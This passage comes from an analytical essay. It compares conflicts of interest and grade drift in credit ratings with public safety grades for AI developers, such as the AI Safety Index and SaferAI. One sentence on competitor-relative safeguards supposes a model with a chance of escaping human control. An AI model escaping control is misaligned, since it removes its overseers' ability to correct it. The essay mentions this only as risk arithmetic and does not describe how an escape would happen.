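The increase is good evidence that payment changed S&P's ratings, but weaker evidence that it made them worse. S&P could have been too strict before 1974. A company that hires a rater also has more reason to share confidential information, some of which will be favourable. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) re-examined the period and found that more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits. After the agencies began charging issuers,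 their ratings also became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to investor-paid ratings.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a contract can give the rater better information and the client more bargaining power. Better information could explain why bonds of lower credit quality gained, because confidential facts may matter most for struggling companies. It is harder to see why better information would especially help issuers who pay larger fees. So some inflation seems likely, but probably less than the full 20% of a category.

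*Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) comes closer to separating the two explanations because it compares ratings with later defaults. It found that companies with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies. If the agency had learned over the years that these companies were safer than they looked, they should have defaulted less often, but they didn't. The benefit was also larger for companies with more incentive to manipulate the information they supplied or to pressure the agency. Investors seem to have noticed, since they paid lower prices for these companies' bonds.

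The evidence on competition is more contested. Moody's and S&P dominated the credit rating market until Fitch grew into a serious third competitor. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses Fitch's growth to test whether competition improved the two incumbents' ratings. As competition from Fitch increased, the incumbents' ratings went up, became less correlated with the yields investors demanded, and predicted default less accurately. This fits the idea that an agency becomes more lenient when its clients can hire a competitor.

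However, Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relationship between Fitch's market share and ratings. Becker and Milbourn's result is therefore at most weak evidence that competition from Fitch raised ratings.

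### Triple-A mortgage securities

The failure of mortgage ratings in 2007 and 2008 was far larger than any failure of corporate bond ratings. To make a mortgage-backed security, a bank pools thousands of home loans and sells claims on the repayments in layers called tranches. The bottom tranche absorbs the first losses, so the top one can be fairly safe even if many of the loans are not. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) often repeats the process with tranches of other securities instead of loans. Banks wanted the tranche with the top rating, AAA, to be as large as possible, because investors paid the most for it.

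Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of residential mortgage-backed securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006. In an April 2007 email that regulators later published, an analyst at one of the main agencies wrote that a structured-product deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

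The agencies then downgraded many of the products they had rated. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz count more than 2,000 downgrades of structured products in November 2007, including 500 tranches that fell by more than ten notches. Over 11,000 of the downgrades in 2007 and 2008 were of securities that had been rated AAA. A downgrade isn't a default, and some of these securities eventually paid in full. But a fall of ten notches means that the original rating was very wrong, the agency was far too slow to revise it, or both.

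An honest agency could also have made terrible mistakes, because subprime lending was new and there was little data to show how the loans would perform in a severe housing downturn. The president of S&P told Congress in 2008 that the agency's data and assumptions had significantly underestimated the severity of what followed. The new market and limited data must be a large part of the explanation, but they don't explain why raters would override their own models in the direction their clients preferred.

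In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) compared the size of the AAA tranche that a rating agency's own model supported with the size the agency approved, for 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007. The approved tranches were 12.1% larger on average. Griffin and Tang also found that the analysts' adjustments made the final ratings less accurate than the model's direct output.

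The pattern of adjustments is even more suspicious than the average adjustment. CDOs got larger adjustments when the model supported only a small AAA tranche, as one would expect if analysts were helping weak deals reach a size that banks could sell. The CDOs with the largest adjustments were later downgraded more severely, but they should have held up as well as the others if analysts had been using good judgement to correct a crude model. This is probably the best evidence that raters inflated their ratings, because it compares the ratings the agency's own method implied with the ratings it published and with how the CDOs later performed.

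Either catering by agencies competing for deals or shopping by banks for the most lenient agency could explain the shortage of AAA collateral in weak deals. If shopping was the main problem, tranches with only one rating should have done worse, since a missing second rating suggests that another agency refused to give an AAA. Benmelech and Dlugosz found this pattern in a sample of CDOs backed by other asset-backed securities, where tranches rated by only one agency, especially S&P, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008.

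*Rating Shopping or Catering?*, by Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, found the opposite for defaults. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, even though investors had paid extra for the second rating. An agency also adjusted its results upwards when its competitor used more lenient assumptions, which looks like catering to keep the business. The two studies use different samples and outcomes, and both mechanisms may have operated, but defaults are a better test than early downgrades because downgrades depend on the agencies' own decisions.

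Another objection is that the comparison with corporate bonds is unfair because banks happened to issue many structured products just before a housing crash. A study summarised by the Review of Finance, an academic journal, addressed this by comparing ratings across types of bond while controlling for date of issue, size, coupon (interest rate) and maturity. The rates of upgrades and downgrades still differed. The study identifies conflicts of interest under the issuer-pays model as the most likely cause, based on weighing possible explanations rather than observing a change in who paid.

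### The defence of issuer payment

Defenders of the issuer-pays model argue that an agency has to protect its reputation, since issuers won't pay for ratings that investors ignore. In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley use a formal model to show how this can keep ratings sound even though issuers pay. They concede that some distortion always remains because issuers can hide ratings they dislike, and they blame the crisis more on regulators' reliance on ratings. Their conclusion differs from that of Mathis and colleagues because an agency's incentive to protect its reputation depends on how much income it would lose without it. That incentive may be strong enough for an agency that rates thousands of ordinary companies.

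Defenders can also point to the agencies' results. *Credit Rating Agencies* (2020), by the economist Michael Mandel for the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, looked back at ten years of default rates and found that lower-rated securities still defaulted at higher rates, even among mortgage-backed securities and CDOs from the crisis.

This counts in the agencies' favour, but it concerns how well ratings rank risks rather than whether they are set at the right level. Ratings that were all two notches too high would still be in the right order. Similarly, uniformly inflated AI safety grades might still help a customer choose between two developers, but they could lead a regulator to make a serious mistake when deciding whether either developer was safe enough.

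Letting investors pay creates its own biases. Many investors, such as insurers, must hold more capital against bonds with lower ratings, so they may want a risky bond with a high yield to have a good rating. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. AI could have a similar problem if businesses that had already built products on a developer's model paid for the developer's grade. A bad grade would be informative, but it could also force them to explain their choice to customers or spend months switching to another model.

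The most direct recent comparison, *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025), found neither payment model consistently better. It compared the corporate bond ratings of three issuer-paid agencies with those of Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and had similar or lower accuracy. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often and made fewer downgrades of several notches at once, but was more likely to reverse a rating change.

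For corporate bonds, differences between agencies seem to matter at least as much as who pays them. But the comparison includes only one investor-paid agency, which differs from S&P in many ways besides who pays it. S&P's own switch to charging issuers in 1974 is a better test of the effect of payment because the agency stayed the same, although it happened half a century ago. Corporate bonds are also the market where one would expect reputation to work best.

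*The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) gives a different argument for charging the company. In their model, a rater observes both the effort of a company's insiders and the company's underlying prospects. Investors want to know what the company is worth, so a rater that sells to them bases its rating only on the underlying prospects. Insiders who may soon sell their shares want a rating that responds to their effort, so a rater that sells to the company bases its rating on both, which gives insiders a reason to work harder.

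The idea could carry over to AI. A developer can't do much about how dangerous its field is, but it can decide how thoroughly to test a model before release. It may be willing to pay for a grade that rewards this testing, which could make everyone safer. However, the result depends on a market price that responds to the rating and on insiders who care about that price. The main model also covers only how a rater weighs its evidence, not the temptation to misreport it. It therefore gives a reason to want developers to pay for a grade, but no reason to think the grade will be accurate.

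Removing the conflict would not make evaluators competent. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* argues that an agency that no longer gains from inflated ratings may still lack both the incentive and the ability to produce accurate ones. The article tests this on S&P's ratings of subprime securities from July 2007 to June 2009, when S&P no longer had a commercial reason to inflate them. Similarly, even a well-funded, fully independent AI evaluator would have trouble forecasting what a developer will do with its next model.

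### Which conditions hold for AI

A developer can shop for grades only if evaluators disagree and it can hide the grades it dislikes. AI evaluators do disagree. SaferAI and the Index, for example, differ about Meta and Google DeepMind. A developer that buys assessments under confidential contracts can keep a bad one private, unless the contract requires publication. Nobody has shown that developers do this with grades, since they don't yet appear to buy any.

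Most public safety grades for AI developers appear to be unsolicited, which provides a protection that the mortgage market largely lacked. Bolton and colleagues leave unsolicited ratings out of their model because they were extremely rare. If a developer bought a B+ while three unpaid graders were giving it a C, journalists and customers could ask about the discrepancy. The developer could answer, perhaps truthfully, that the paid evaluator had seen confidential evidence. The protection would weaken if donors lost interest in funding unpaid graders once paid grades became common.

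Catering is more of a concern. The Index covers only nine companies, so an evaluator that specialises in frontier developers might have three or four paying clients. By the earlier calculation, leniency would be profitable if the chance of exposure were below 33% with three clients, or 25% with four. The subprime market was less concentrated, with 12 arrangers providing 80% of the business in the regulator's sample.

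Exposing an inflated grade would also be slow and uncertain, because there are few developers and serious failures are rare. When a failure occurs, outsiders may not learn whether the evaluator saw warning signs, because its notes are confidential. Inaccurate corporate bond ratings are much easier to expose, since many borrowers default every year.

Evaluators differ in whether they meet the condition that Mathis and colleagues identify, which is having enough income from other work. A government institute doesn't need developers' fees. An accounting firm with thousands of other clients could afford to lose one AI company, although it might also hope to sell that company tax advice. A start-up that gets almost all its revenue from two or three developers doesn't meet the condition.

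On most of these points, a paid AI safety grade would be more like a CDO rating than a corporate bond rating. The subject is new and complicated, the methods leave plenty of room for judgement, and the clients are few and large. The analogy isn't exact, because a bank could keep redesigning a security until the top tranche qualified, while a developer can't divide itself into safe and unsafe parts. Still, payment would probably inflate safety grades by more than the modest amount Jiang and colleagues found for corporate bonds. How much more is a guess, and none of the bond studies randomly assigned who paid, unlike an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

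An evaluator that refuses fees still depends on developers for access. It needs the next model before release, enough time to test it, and answers from the company's staff. SecureBio got less time with Astra than OpenAI had agreed to. There is no sign that this was a punishment, but it shows that the developer controls how long an evaluator can test. An evaluator without access has less to publish, so it may struggle to attract donors and staff. The same condition for leniency applies, with the value of continued access replacing the fee.

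An evaluator that reviews one model for free may still grade generously if it hopes for a paid contract on the next, or if its staff hope for jobs at the developer. *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, by Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, lists competition for analysts among the factors that change how much a rating agency's reputation is worth to it. The pressure may well be stronger on AI evaluators than on rating agencies, because developers can pay far more than a nonprofit and recruit from the same small group of specialists.

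Developers' control over access can raise grades even when every evaluator is honest and indifferent to money. Suppose some evaluators have stricter standards than others, and each applies its standards consistently. If developers keep inviting back the ones whose reports they like, the lenient evaluators will get more models to test, more experience and more publicity, while the strict ones will have to work from public documents. The average grade based on inside access would then rise over the years, even though no evaluator had changed its standards.

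## How grades drift over time

The same letter grade can come to mean a different level of safety, even if no developer pays the evaluator. The AI Safety Index gave Anthropic a C+ in Summer 2025, Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, with scores of 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66. These scores don't show that Anthropic was about as safe in July 2026 as it had been a year earlier, because the rubric, the reviewers and Anthropic's models all changed in between.

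### Grading on a curve

Suppose an evaluator ranks five developers and gives the best an A, the next a B, and so on down to F. Two years later, more capable models have doubled each developer's yearly risk of a serious failure. The last column shows the grades if the evaluator had instead set a maximum yearly risk for each letter in 2026 and kept it (1% for an A, 2% for a B, 4% for a C and 6% for a D).

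| Developer | Risk in 2026 | Risk in 2028 | Grade on a curve, both years | 2028 grade with fixed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1% | 2% | A | B |
| Q | 2% | 4% | B | C |
| R | 4% | 8% | C | F |
| S | 6% | 12% | D | F |
| T | 10% | 20% | F | F |

When developers are graded on a curve, no grade changes, even though the chance that at least one of the five has a serious failure within a year rises from 21% to 39%, if failures are independent. The evaluator ranks the developers correctly in both years, so a customer choosing between P and T loses no information. But a legislator who uses the grades to decide whether the industry needs regulation can't tell from them that the risk has risen.

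The Future of Life Institute tries to keep its grades from drifting by giving reviewers grading scales based on absolute standards. But it's hard to judge what "good" means in a new industry without looking at the best existing company. In Summer 2025, the institute advised four companies to publish whistleblowing policies "to match OpenAI's transparency standard". If the leading company's practices get worse, a standard based on them may fall too.

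Even under an absolute standard for safety practices, the risk behind a given grade can grow. A developer that applies the same tests and safeguards to a much more capable model would earn the same grade but probably run a larger risk. Anthropic's flagship model in the Summer 2025 edition was Claude 4 Opus. By the Summer 2026 edition, Anthropic had built Mythos, a much more capable model that found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. A steady C+ over that year would mean that the danger had grown, unless Anthropic's safeguards had improved to match.

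### Three editions of the AI Safety Index

The table compares the three editions and breaks down Anthropic's grade.

| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | B | C+ |
| Current harms | B− | C+ | B− |
| Safety frameworks | C | C+ | B− |
| Existential safety | D | D | D+ |
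| Governance | A− | B− | B |
| Information sharing | A− | A− | B+ |
| Overall | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |

Every domain grade changed at least once, and the changes happened to cancel out. Some had little to do with Anthropic. For example, its governance score fell from 3.70 to 2.82 between the first two editions, but much of that fall may have come from the Future of Life Institute moving lobbying from governance to the information sharing domain in the Winter edition. Reviewers had weighted lobbying heavily in Summer 2025, and it had helped Anthropic's governance score because the company had opposed a federal ban on state AI laws.

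Anthropic's risk assessment score rose from 2.50 to 3.18. In Summer 2025, reviewers had praised Anthropic as the only company to run a human uplift trial on its flagship model, but in the Winter edition they noted that it had not run one in its latest round of tests. The score could have risen because other improvements outweighed the missing trial, or because the two new reviewers were more generous.

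The clearest sign of a moving standard is DeepSeek's score for current harms, which nearly doubled from 0.85 to 1.67 between the two 2025 editions, even though both list the same flagship model, R1. In Summer 2025, reviewers had singled the company out for high failure rates when testers tried to break its model's safeguards. The Future of Life Institute then replaced the two one-off robustness tests, which nobody could repeat on newer models, with a different set of benchmarks. It also began briefing reviewers on Chinese regulation, including a binding rule on labelling AI-generated content. These changes were sensible, and the briefing corrected a Western bias that the institute had admitted. But DeepSeek's overall grade went from an F to a D and back to an F within a year, and much of that movement probably reflects changes in the Index.

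Only four reviewers served on all three panels. If every reviewer grades every domain, replacing one of the seven with someone who grades one notch (0.3 points) higher throughout adds about 0.04 to every company's score. This would have been just enough to raise Anthropic's C+ to a B− in Summer 2026. OpenAI's grade did change that year, from C+ to C, because its score fell by 0.03, while Google DeepMind kept its C even though its score fell by 0.07.

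Changing the list of companies also affects the industry average. The average score fell from 1.56 in Winter 2025 to 1.27 in Summer 2026, and about 40% of that drop came from adding Mistral, the lowest scorer. Among the eight companies in both editions, the average fell to 1.39.

Anthropic's repeated C+ therefore supports only a comparison with other companies. Each panel ranked Anthropic first, 0.36 to 0.54 points ahead of OpenAI, even as the reviewers and indicators changed. The repeated grade doesn't show whether Anthropic's practices got better or worse. The current panel could test this by regrading a few old evidence sheets alongside the new ones. If it gave Anthropic's Summer 2025 evidence a 2.3 instead of a 2.64, for example, the standard would have become stricter and the company would have improved. The old sheets are public, so this would take only the reviewers' time.

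### Better documents without better practice

Grades can also drift because developers read the rubric and respond to it. The Summer 2025 edition listed ways for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort", and many of the suggestions were documents to publish, such as a whistleblowing policy or a safety framework. OpenAI was then the only company in the Index with a public whistleblowing policy. By Summer 2026 Anthropic had published one, and Google DeepMind and Meta had given the Future of Life Institute some details of theirs. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that its survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. He has an interest in saying so, but his claim fits the rise in the number of companies answering the survey, from three in Summer 2025 to five in each later edition.

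Publishing a policy is a real improvement if employees can hold the company to it. However, the Summer 2026 reviewers found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud did not match their policies. Meta scored reasonably well on policy quality while enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising the company. The four companies without a safety framework also got some credit in that domain for signing voluntary commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference".

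*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* shows that wording can directly affect a score. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and wrote that it "would" take various actions. The August version of its framework dropped the testing commitment and often used "may" instead. SaferAI lowered its scores for outside verification, information sharing and escalation of problems. This was the right response to weaker promises, but a developer could presumably raise its score by changing "may" back to "would". On 16 of the study's 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers scored highest, possibly because it's easier to promise an annual external audit if your models are unlikely to need the strictest safeguards soon.

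The distortion can also run in the other direction. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, so their lawyers have a reason to write "may" even if the developers' practices haven't changed. SaferAI accepts that a company could even strengthen its internal processes while simplifying its public documents.

### Old evidence and weaker pledges

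A grade that was accurate when the evaluator collected the evidence can be wrong by the time anyone reads it. Staff collected evidence for the Winter 2025 edition until 8 November and published in December. By then, as the report acknowledged, Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all released newer models. Anyone who looked up a grade at the end of June 2026 was relying on evidence nearly eight months old. The next edition had the same problem, because its reviewers received their evidence on 3 June and Anthropic released Fable 5 later that month. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend the model, citing national security.

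A policy change can attract less attention than a new model but matter more, particularly for a grade that rests on written commitments. The Summer 2026 reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Anthropic, for example, replaced its pledge with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors did.

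Axios points out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns, so they may have judged these revisions harshly. But SaferAI separately noted that Anthropic had removed its unilateral pause commitments. It also credited Anthropic with explaining its reasons at length, whereas xAI gave no clear justification for its changes. An explanation doesn't make up for the weaker promise, but it helps outsiders judge whether the company learned something or simply found the promise inconvenient.

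The grades barely reflected the retreat from safety pledges. Between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B− and Meta's rose from D+ to C−. OpenAI's stayed at C+, and Google DeepMind's fell from C+ to C. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But the two frameworks whose grades rose were more detailed than most, and the panel apparently gave that more weight than the lost pledges. This may be reasonable for a grade that covers everything in a framework, but someone who saw only the grades would have thought that two of the four companies had become more committed to safety.

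### Safeguards that depend on competitors

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks explicitly or implicitly considered their risks relative to competitors' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Some of their frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones.

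These clauses have changed quickly. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could do so if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and lobbied for regulation. It has since replaced that version of its policy. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. It must first confirm that a competitor has gone ahead without comparable safeguards, judge that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind added a clause in February 2025 and removed part of it that September.

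The argument for such clauses is reasonable, but only for some kinds of misuse. If a terrorist can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, strict safeguards on another's may be a heavy burden and protect nobody. A careful developer that falls behind could also lose its influence over how the industry behaves. But bad medical advice harms more people if more people use a badly protected model, whatever competitors do. Similarly, if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second model with the same chance roughly doubles the total risk. Williams and colleagues add that a company would struggle to verify a competitor's capabilities and safeguards from the outside, and has a commercial reason to underestimate those safeguards.

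Small exceptions can also accumulate. Suppose companies take turns relaxing their safeguards, and each treats a 5% increase in total risk as too small to be meaningful. Total risk doubles after 15 such decisions (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08), which four companies could reach by making no more than four each. The companies' ranking might never change, so an evaluator who graded on a curve would report no change.

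Some developers reserve the right to lower their safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model. A forward-looking grade for one of these developers is partly a forecast of its competitors' behaviour. A dangerous release by the least careful company would allow several better-graded companies to lower their safeguards at once. An evaluator could publish two grades, one for what the developer will do regardless of its competitors and one for what it will do if they all behave well.

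### Credit standards have moved both ways

Standards can also tighten while issuers pay, as they did for decades in corporate bond ratings. By the 1990s, agencies were downgrading more American companies than they upgraded, and many observers concluded that companies had become riskier. Blume, Lim and MacKinlay (1998), in *The Declining Credit Quality of U.S. Corporate Debt*, tested whether the agencies had become stricter. They estimated how ratings depended on companies' finances and the risk of their shares, and let the standard vary from year to year between 1978 and 1995. A company with the same measured characteristics tended to get a lower rating in later years, so tighter standards explained at least part of the decline in ratings.

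*Have Rating Agencies Become More Conservative?* (Baghai, Servaes and Tamayo, 2014) extended the analysis to 1985–2009 and found that ratings fell by an average of three notches for companies with the same characteristics, roughly the distance from A to BBB. The stricter standard did not seem fully justified, because defaults had declined over the period. Investors partly corrected for this by charging the affected companies less interest than others with the same rating. Even so, those companies borrowed less and grew more slowly, so an overly strict grade does harm too.

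It is hard to hold a company's characteristics constant when comparing ratings over time. *Tightening Credit Standards* (Jorion, Shi and Zhang, 2009) argues that the quality of companies' accounts had declined, so the same reported profit was weaker evidence of financial health. An agency that noticed this would give lower ratings for the same reported figures without tightening its standard. Similarly, if AI developers learn to write safety reports that please graders, an evaluator should require a better report for the same grade.

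Standards can also differ between types of borrower at the same time. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund (2017), in *Credit Ratings Across Asset Classes*, compared three decades of ratings and found very different default rates for the same letter grade. Government and municipal bonds defaulted less often than corporate bonds with the same initial rating, while structured products defaulted more often. In 2010 Moody's moved its American municipal ratings onto the scale it used for other borrowers, which raised some of them by up to three notches even though the cities hadn't become any safer.

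Mistral makes a related complaint about its F in the Index. Its models are open-weight, so anyone can download and modify them, and it told Axios that customers can add the safety controls they need. If many do, the F may overstate the danger of Mistral's models in ordinary business use more than it would for a company that controls its own product. But criminals can also download the models and remove the safeguards. Open weights also don't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework.

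### Stable ratings and late downgrades

Rating agencies are deliberately slow to change ratings. Many investors have rules that force them to sell a bond if it falls below a certain grade, and they don't want to sell and then buy back because a company had one bad quarter. Agencies therefore try to rate "through the cycle", ignoring changes they expect to be temporary. *How Rating Agencies Achieve Rating Stability* (Altman and Rijken, 2004) found that this long-term view explained only part of the stability. Agencies also waited until a rating was clearly out of line with a company's condition, and then moved it only part of the way, so one downgrade made another more likely.

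This policy does harm when a company deteriorates quickly. The main agencies rated Enron as investment grade until four days before it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, and Lehman Brothers still had single-A ratings on the day it failed in 2008. Investors who relied on those ratings held overpriced bonds for too long. A late downgrade can also make the crisis worse. When agencies downgraded the insurer AIG on the day Lehman failed, its contracts required it to hand over more than $10 billion in additional collateral, which it didn't have. The government rescued it the next day. Agencies know a downgrade can do this, so they have another reason to wait, and waiting makes the eventual downgrade larger.

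Faster updates also have a downside. The investor-paid agency Egan-Jones updates its ratings quickly but often reverses them. An AI evaluator faces the same trade-off between speed and stability. A change of 0.03 in an Index score is almost certainly noise, and a customer shouldn't switch suppliers because of it.

The case for smoothing is much weaker for AI, though. A company's profits often recover after a recession, so ignoring a temporary fall can make a rating more accurate. The capabilities of frontier models don't fall back in the same way, and a developer that abandons a safety pledge may never restore it. If a developer's true score drops from 2.7 to 1.5 after it cuts its safety team, and the evaluator closes half of the remaining gap in each edition, the next three published scores would be 2.10, 1.80 and 1.65. With two editions a year, the letter grade would take about a year and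 a half to fall from B− to the correct D+. The developer could release several new models in that time. Giving grades an expiry date, or requiring a new assessment after each major release, would limit the delay.

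## How a relative grade comes to be read as a guarantee

Anthropic's C+ in the Summer 2026 Index summed up the judgement of seven experts who worked mostly from public documents. They thought the company's practices were better on the whole than those of eight competitors, but well short of what they should be. A customer who hears only that Anthropic got the best grade may conclude that an outside body has found its models safe. The meaning of credit ratings changed in a similar way over several decades, and laws and contracts then made the change very hard to undo.

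### What drops out of a letter

The scope of the assessment is easily lost when people repeat only the grade. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), many of whose readers buy technology for businesses, said that the Index's scores are "not certifications of how safely individual models perform in production". It also said that the evidence stopped in early June and that nobody had audited the companies' products. These limits are missing from the headline, and would also be missing from a spreadsheet of suppliers that lists only the safety grade.

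Readers may also misunderstand what a grade measures. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research distinguishes between assessing whether a developer is handling its current risks and whether it is on track to handle later ones. He classes SaferAI's ratings as covering only preparedness for later risks, and the Index and AI Lab Watch as covering both. A hospital choosing a chatbot this year mostly needs to know about current risks, so a good grade for preparedness could mislead it.

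A letter grade also doesn't show how the evaluator treated missing evidence. If the evaluator makes its best guess, a developer with unusually poor practices gains by keeping them secret. If it assumes the worst, the grade is no longer its honest estimate of the risk. AI Lab Watch initially rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little, and according to Shlegeris, some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible. Both policies are defensible, but readers who don't know which one was used can't tell whether a D means that the evaluator thinks the developer's practices are bad or that the developer wouldn't disclose them.

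Confidential evidence makes it even harder for readers to recover the caveats. Shlegeris uses "evidence-laundering", which he doesn't intend as an insult, for a report whose conclusion relies on facts it leaves out. For example, an evaluator might see a developer's internal records and publish only its conclusion that the risks look acceptable. He classifies the Index, AI Lab Watch and SaferAI as not doing this, so a sceptical reader can go through the same documents and disagree. A paid evaluator with inside access would probably have better evidence, but its readers would have to trust the conclusion. They also couldn't tell whether the evaluator had left out a fact because it was commercially sensitive or because it was embarrassing.

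### A ranking becomes a pass mark

A ranking can be accurate even if the top grade is far from safe. *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (Partnoy, 1999) cites a study of corporate bonds between 1900 and 1943 that found a default rate of 10% for bonds Moody's rated Aaa and over 40% for bonds it rated Ba. Moody's had put the two groups in the right order, but an investor who took Aaa to mean "will not default" would have been wrong about a tenth of the time.

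Credit ratings gained a pass mark when people began dividing the scale in two. Bonds rated BBB or better are "investment grade", and bonds rated BB or worse are "speculative". The difference in risk between a weak BBB and a strong BB may be tiny, but the two names make them sound like different kinds of bond.

American bank regulators gave the line legal force in the 1930s. In 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, the official who supervises national banks, ruled that banks could value bonds rated BBB or better at what they had paid for them. They had to write off part of the value of bonds with lower ratings. In February 1936 the Comptroller prohibited banks from buying bonds that were "distinctly and predominantly speculative". A footnote referred banks to "recognized rating manuals" for the meaning of these terms, and in doubtful cases a bank needed support from at least two manuals. Of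 about 2,000 publicly traded bond issues, more than 1,000 did not meet this standard.

Bankers protested that the ruling would give banks a false sense of security about any bond that passed. The Missouri Bankers Association called the delegation of judgement to private agencies "unprecedented in our history". In May the Comptroller tried to correct the impression by telling a convention of California bankers that bank directors remained responsible for their investments even after checking a bond's rating.

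His speech seems to have made little difference. Gilbert Harold, who published a book on bond ratings in 1938, wrote that everyone in the bond trade knew a bond rated below BBB could "almost never be sold to a bank". Issuers also began to seek ratings before selling their bonds, whereas agencies had previously rated bonds only after they were on the market. The Comptroller's caveat was clear, but banks risked little by ignoring it because only the pass mark was binding.

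### The 1975 rule and the mandates that followed

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, proposed the most consequential rule in 1973 and adopted it in 1975. Broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for clients and for themselves, must hold a minimum amount of capital in case their investments lose value. When a firm calculates its capital, it deducts a percentage, called a haircut, from the market value of each holding. The rule made the haircut smaller for bonds with good enough ratings.

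Suppose the haircut is 5% for a highly rated bond and 15% for a lower-rated one. A firm that holds $100 million of the first can count $95 million towards its capital, but only $85 million if it holds the second. The extra $10 million is valuable to the firm even if its own analysts think the two bonds are equally risky.

The SEC accepted such ratings only from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", because otherwise a firm could have set up its own agency. The rule left that term undefined, so SEC staff decided case by case, and their main criterion was whether the market already used an agency's ratings widely. New agencies struggled to meet it, because investors preferred ratings that counted under the rules. According to the economist Lawrence White (2009), only Moody's, S&P and Fitch had the status by the end of 2000. He told the US Senate that regulators had given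 the agencies' judgements "the force of law".

Other regulators copied the idea. From 1991, for instance, a money market fund, which savers treat almost like a bank account, could buy a rated security only if it had one of the two highest short-term ratings. By 2005 at least 8 federal statutes, 47 federal rules and 100 state laws referred to ratings. Investors also wrote ratings into their own rules. Time (2008) reported that many institutional investors could not own bonds below investment grade. Loan documents and other private contracts used ratings too, including the collateral agreements that ruined AIG.

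The people who used the ratings treated them as a guarantee, though none of these rules required the agencies to promise anything. S&P could go on describing its ratings as a view of the rank order of default risk, while a pension fund's mandate allowed it to buy a bond because it was rated BBB.

### Ratings as licences

Partnoy calls a rating with legal consequences a "regulatory licence". He argues that once the law requires ratings, the agencies sell both information about risk and permission to avoid the costs of regulation, and that customers will pay for the permission even if the information is worthless.

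He illustrates this with an imaginary company that certifies meat. At first shoppers rely on its certificates only because they have proved accurate, so the company loses business if it approves bad meat. The government then rules that shops may sell only Grade A meat, and that only a few approved companies may award the grade. The certifier can now charge more, because it has few competitors. It can also approve meat bulked with fat and filler, since shops need the certificate even if shoppers no longer believe it. It now risks losing business only if the government withdraws its approval.

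*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) models a similar argument formally and reaches a more qualified result. Rules that favour highly rated securities always increase their volume, but can make ratings either more or less informative. If the regulatory advantage is large enough, the agency does better by inflating its ratings than by finding out which issuers are sound.

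An example much cruder than their model shows why. Suppose half of all bonds are good and half are bad, and it costs an agency $1 per bond to tell them apart. Investors will pay $4 more for a bond they know to be good than for an unrated one, plus an amount y for the regulatory advantage of a top rating. The agency can charge issuers the full benefit of the rating. If it investigates and gives the top rating only to good bonds, its average profit per bond is

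0.5 × (4 + y) − 1 = 1 + 0.5y

If it gives every bond the top rating without looking, investors learn nothing and the $4 disappears. But every issuer will still pay y for the regulatory advantage, and the agency spends nothing on research. This is more profitable when

y > 1 + 0.5y, or y > 2

With a regulatory advantage worth $1, the agency makes $1.50 per bond by investigating and $1 by approving everything. With an advantage worth $3, it makes $2.50 by investigating and $3 by approving everything. Everyone in this example knows the top rating is uninformative and buys it anyway, unlike in models where agencies inflate ratings to exploit trusting investors.

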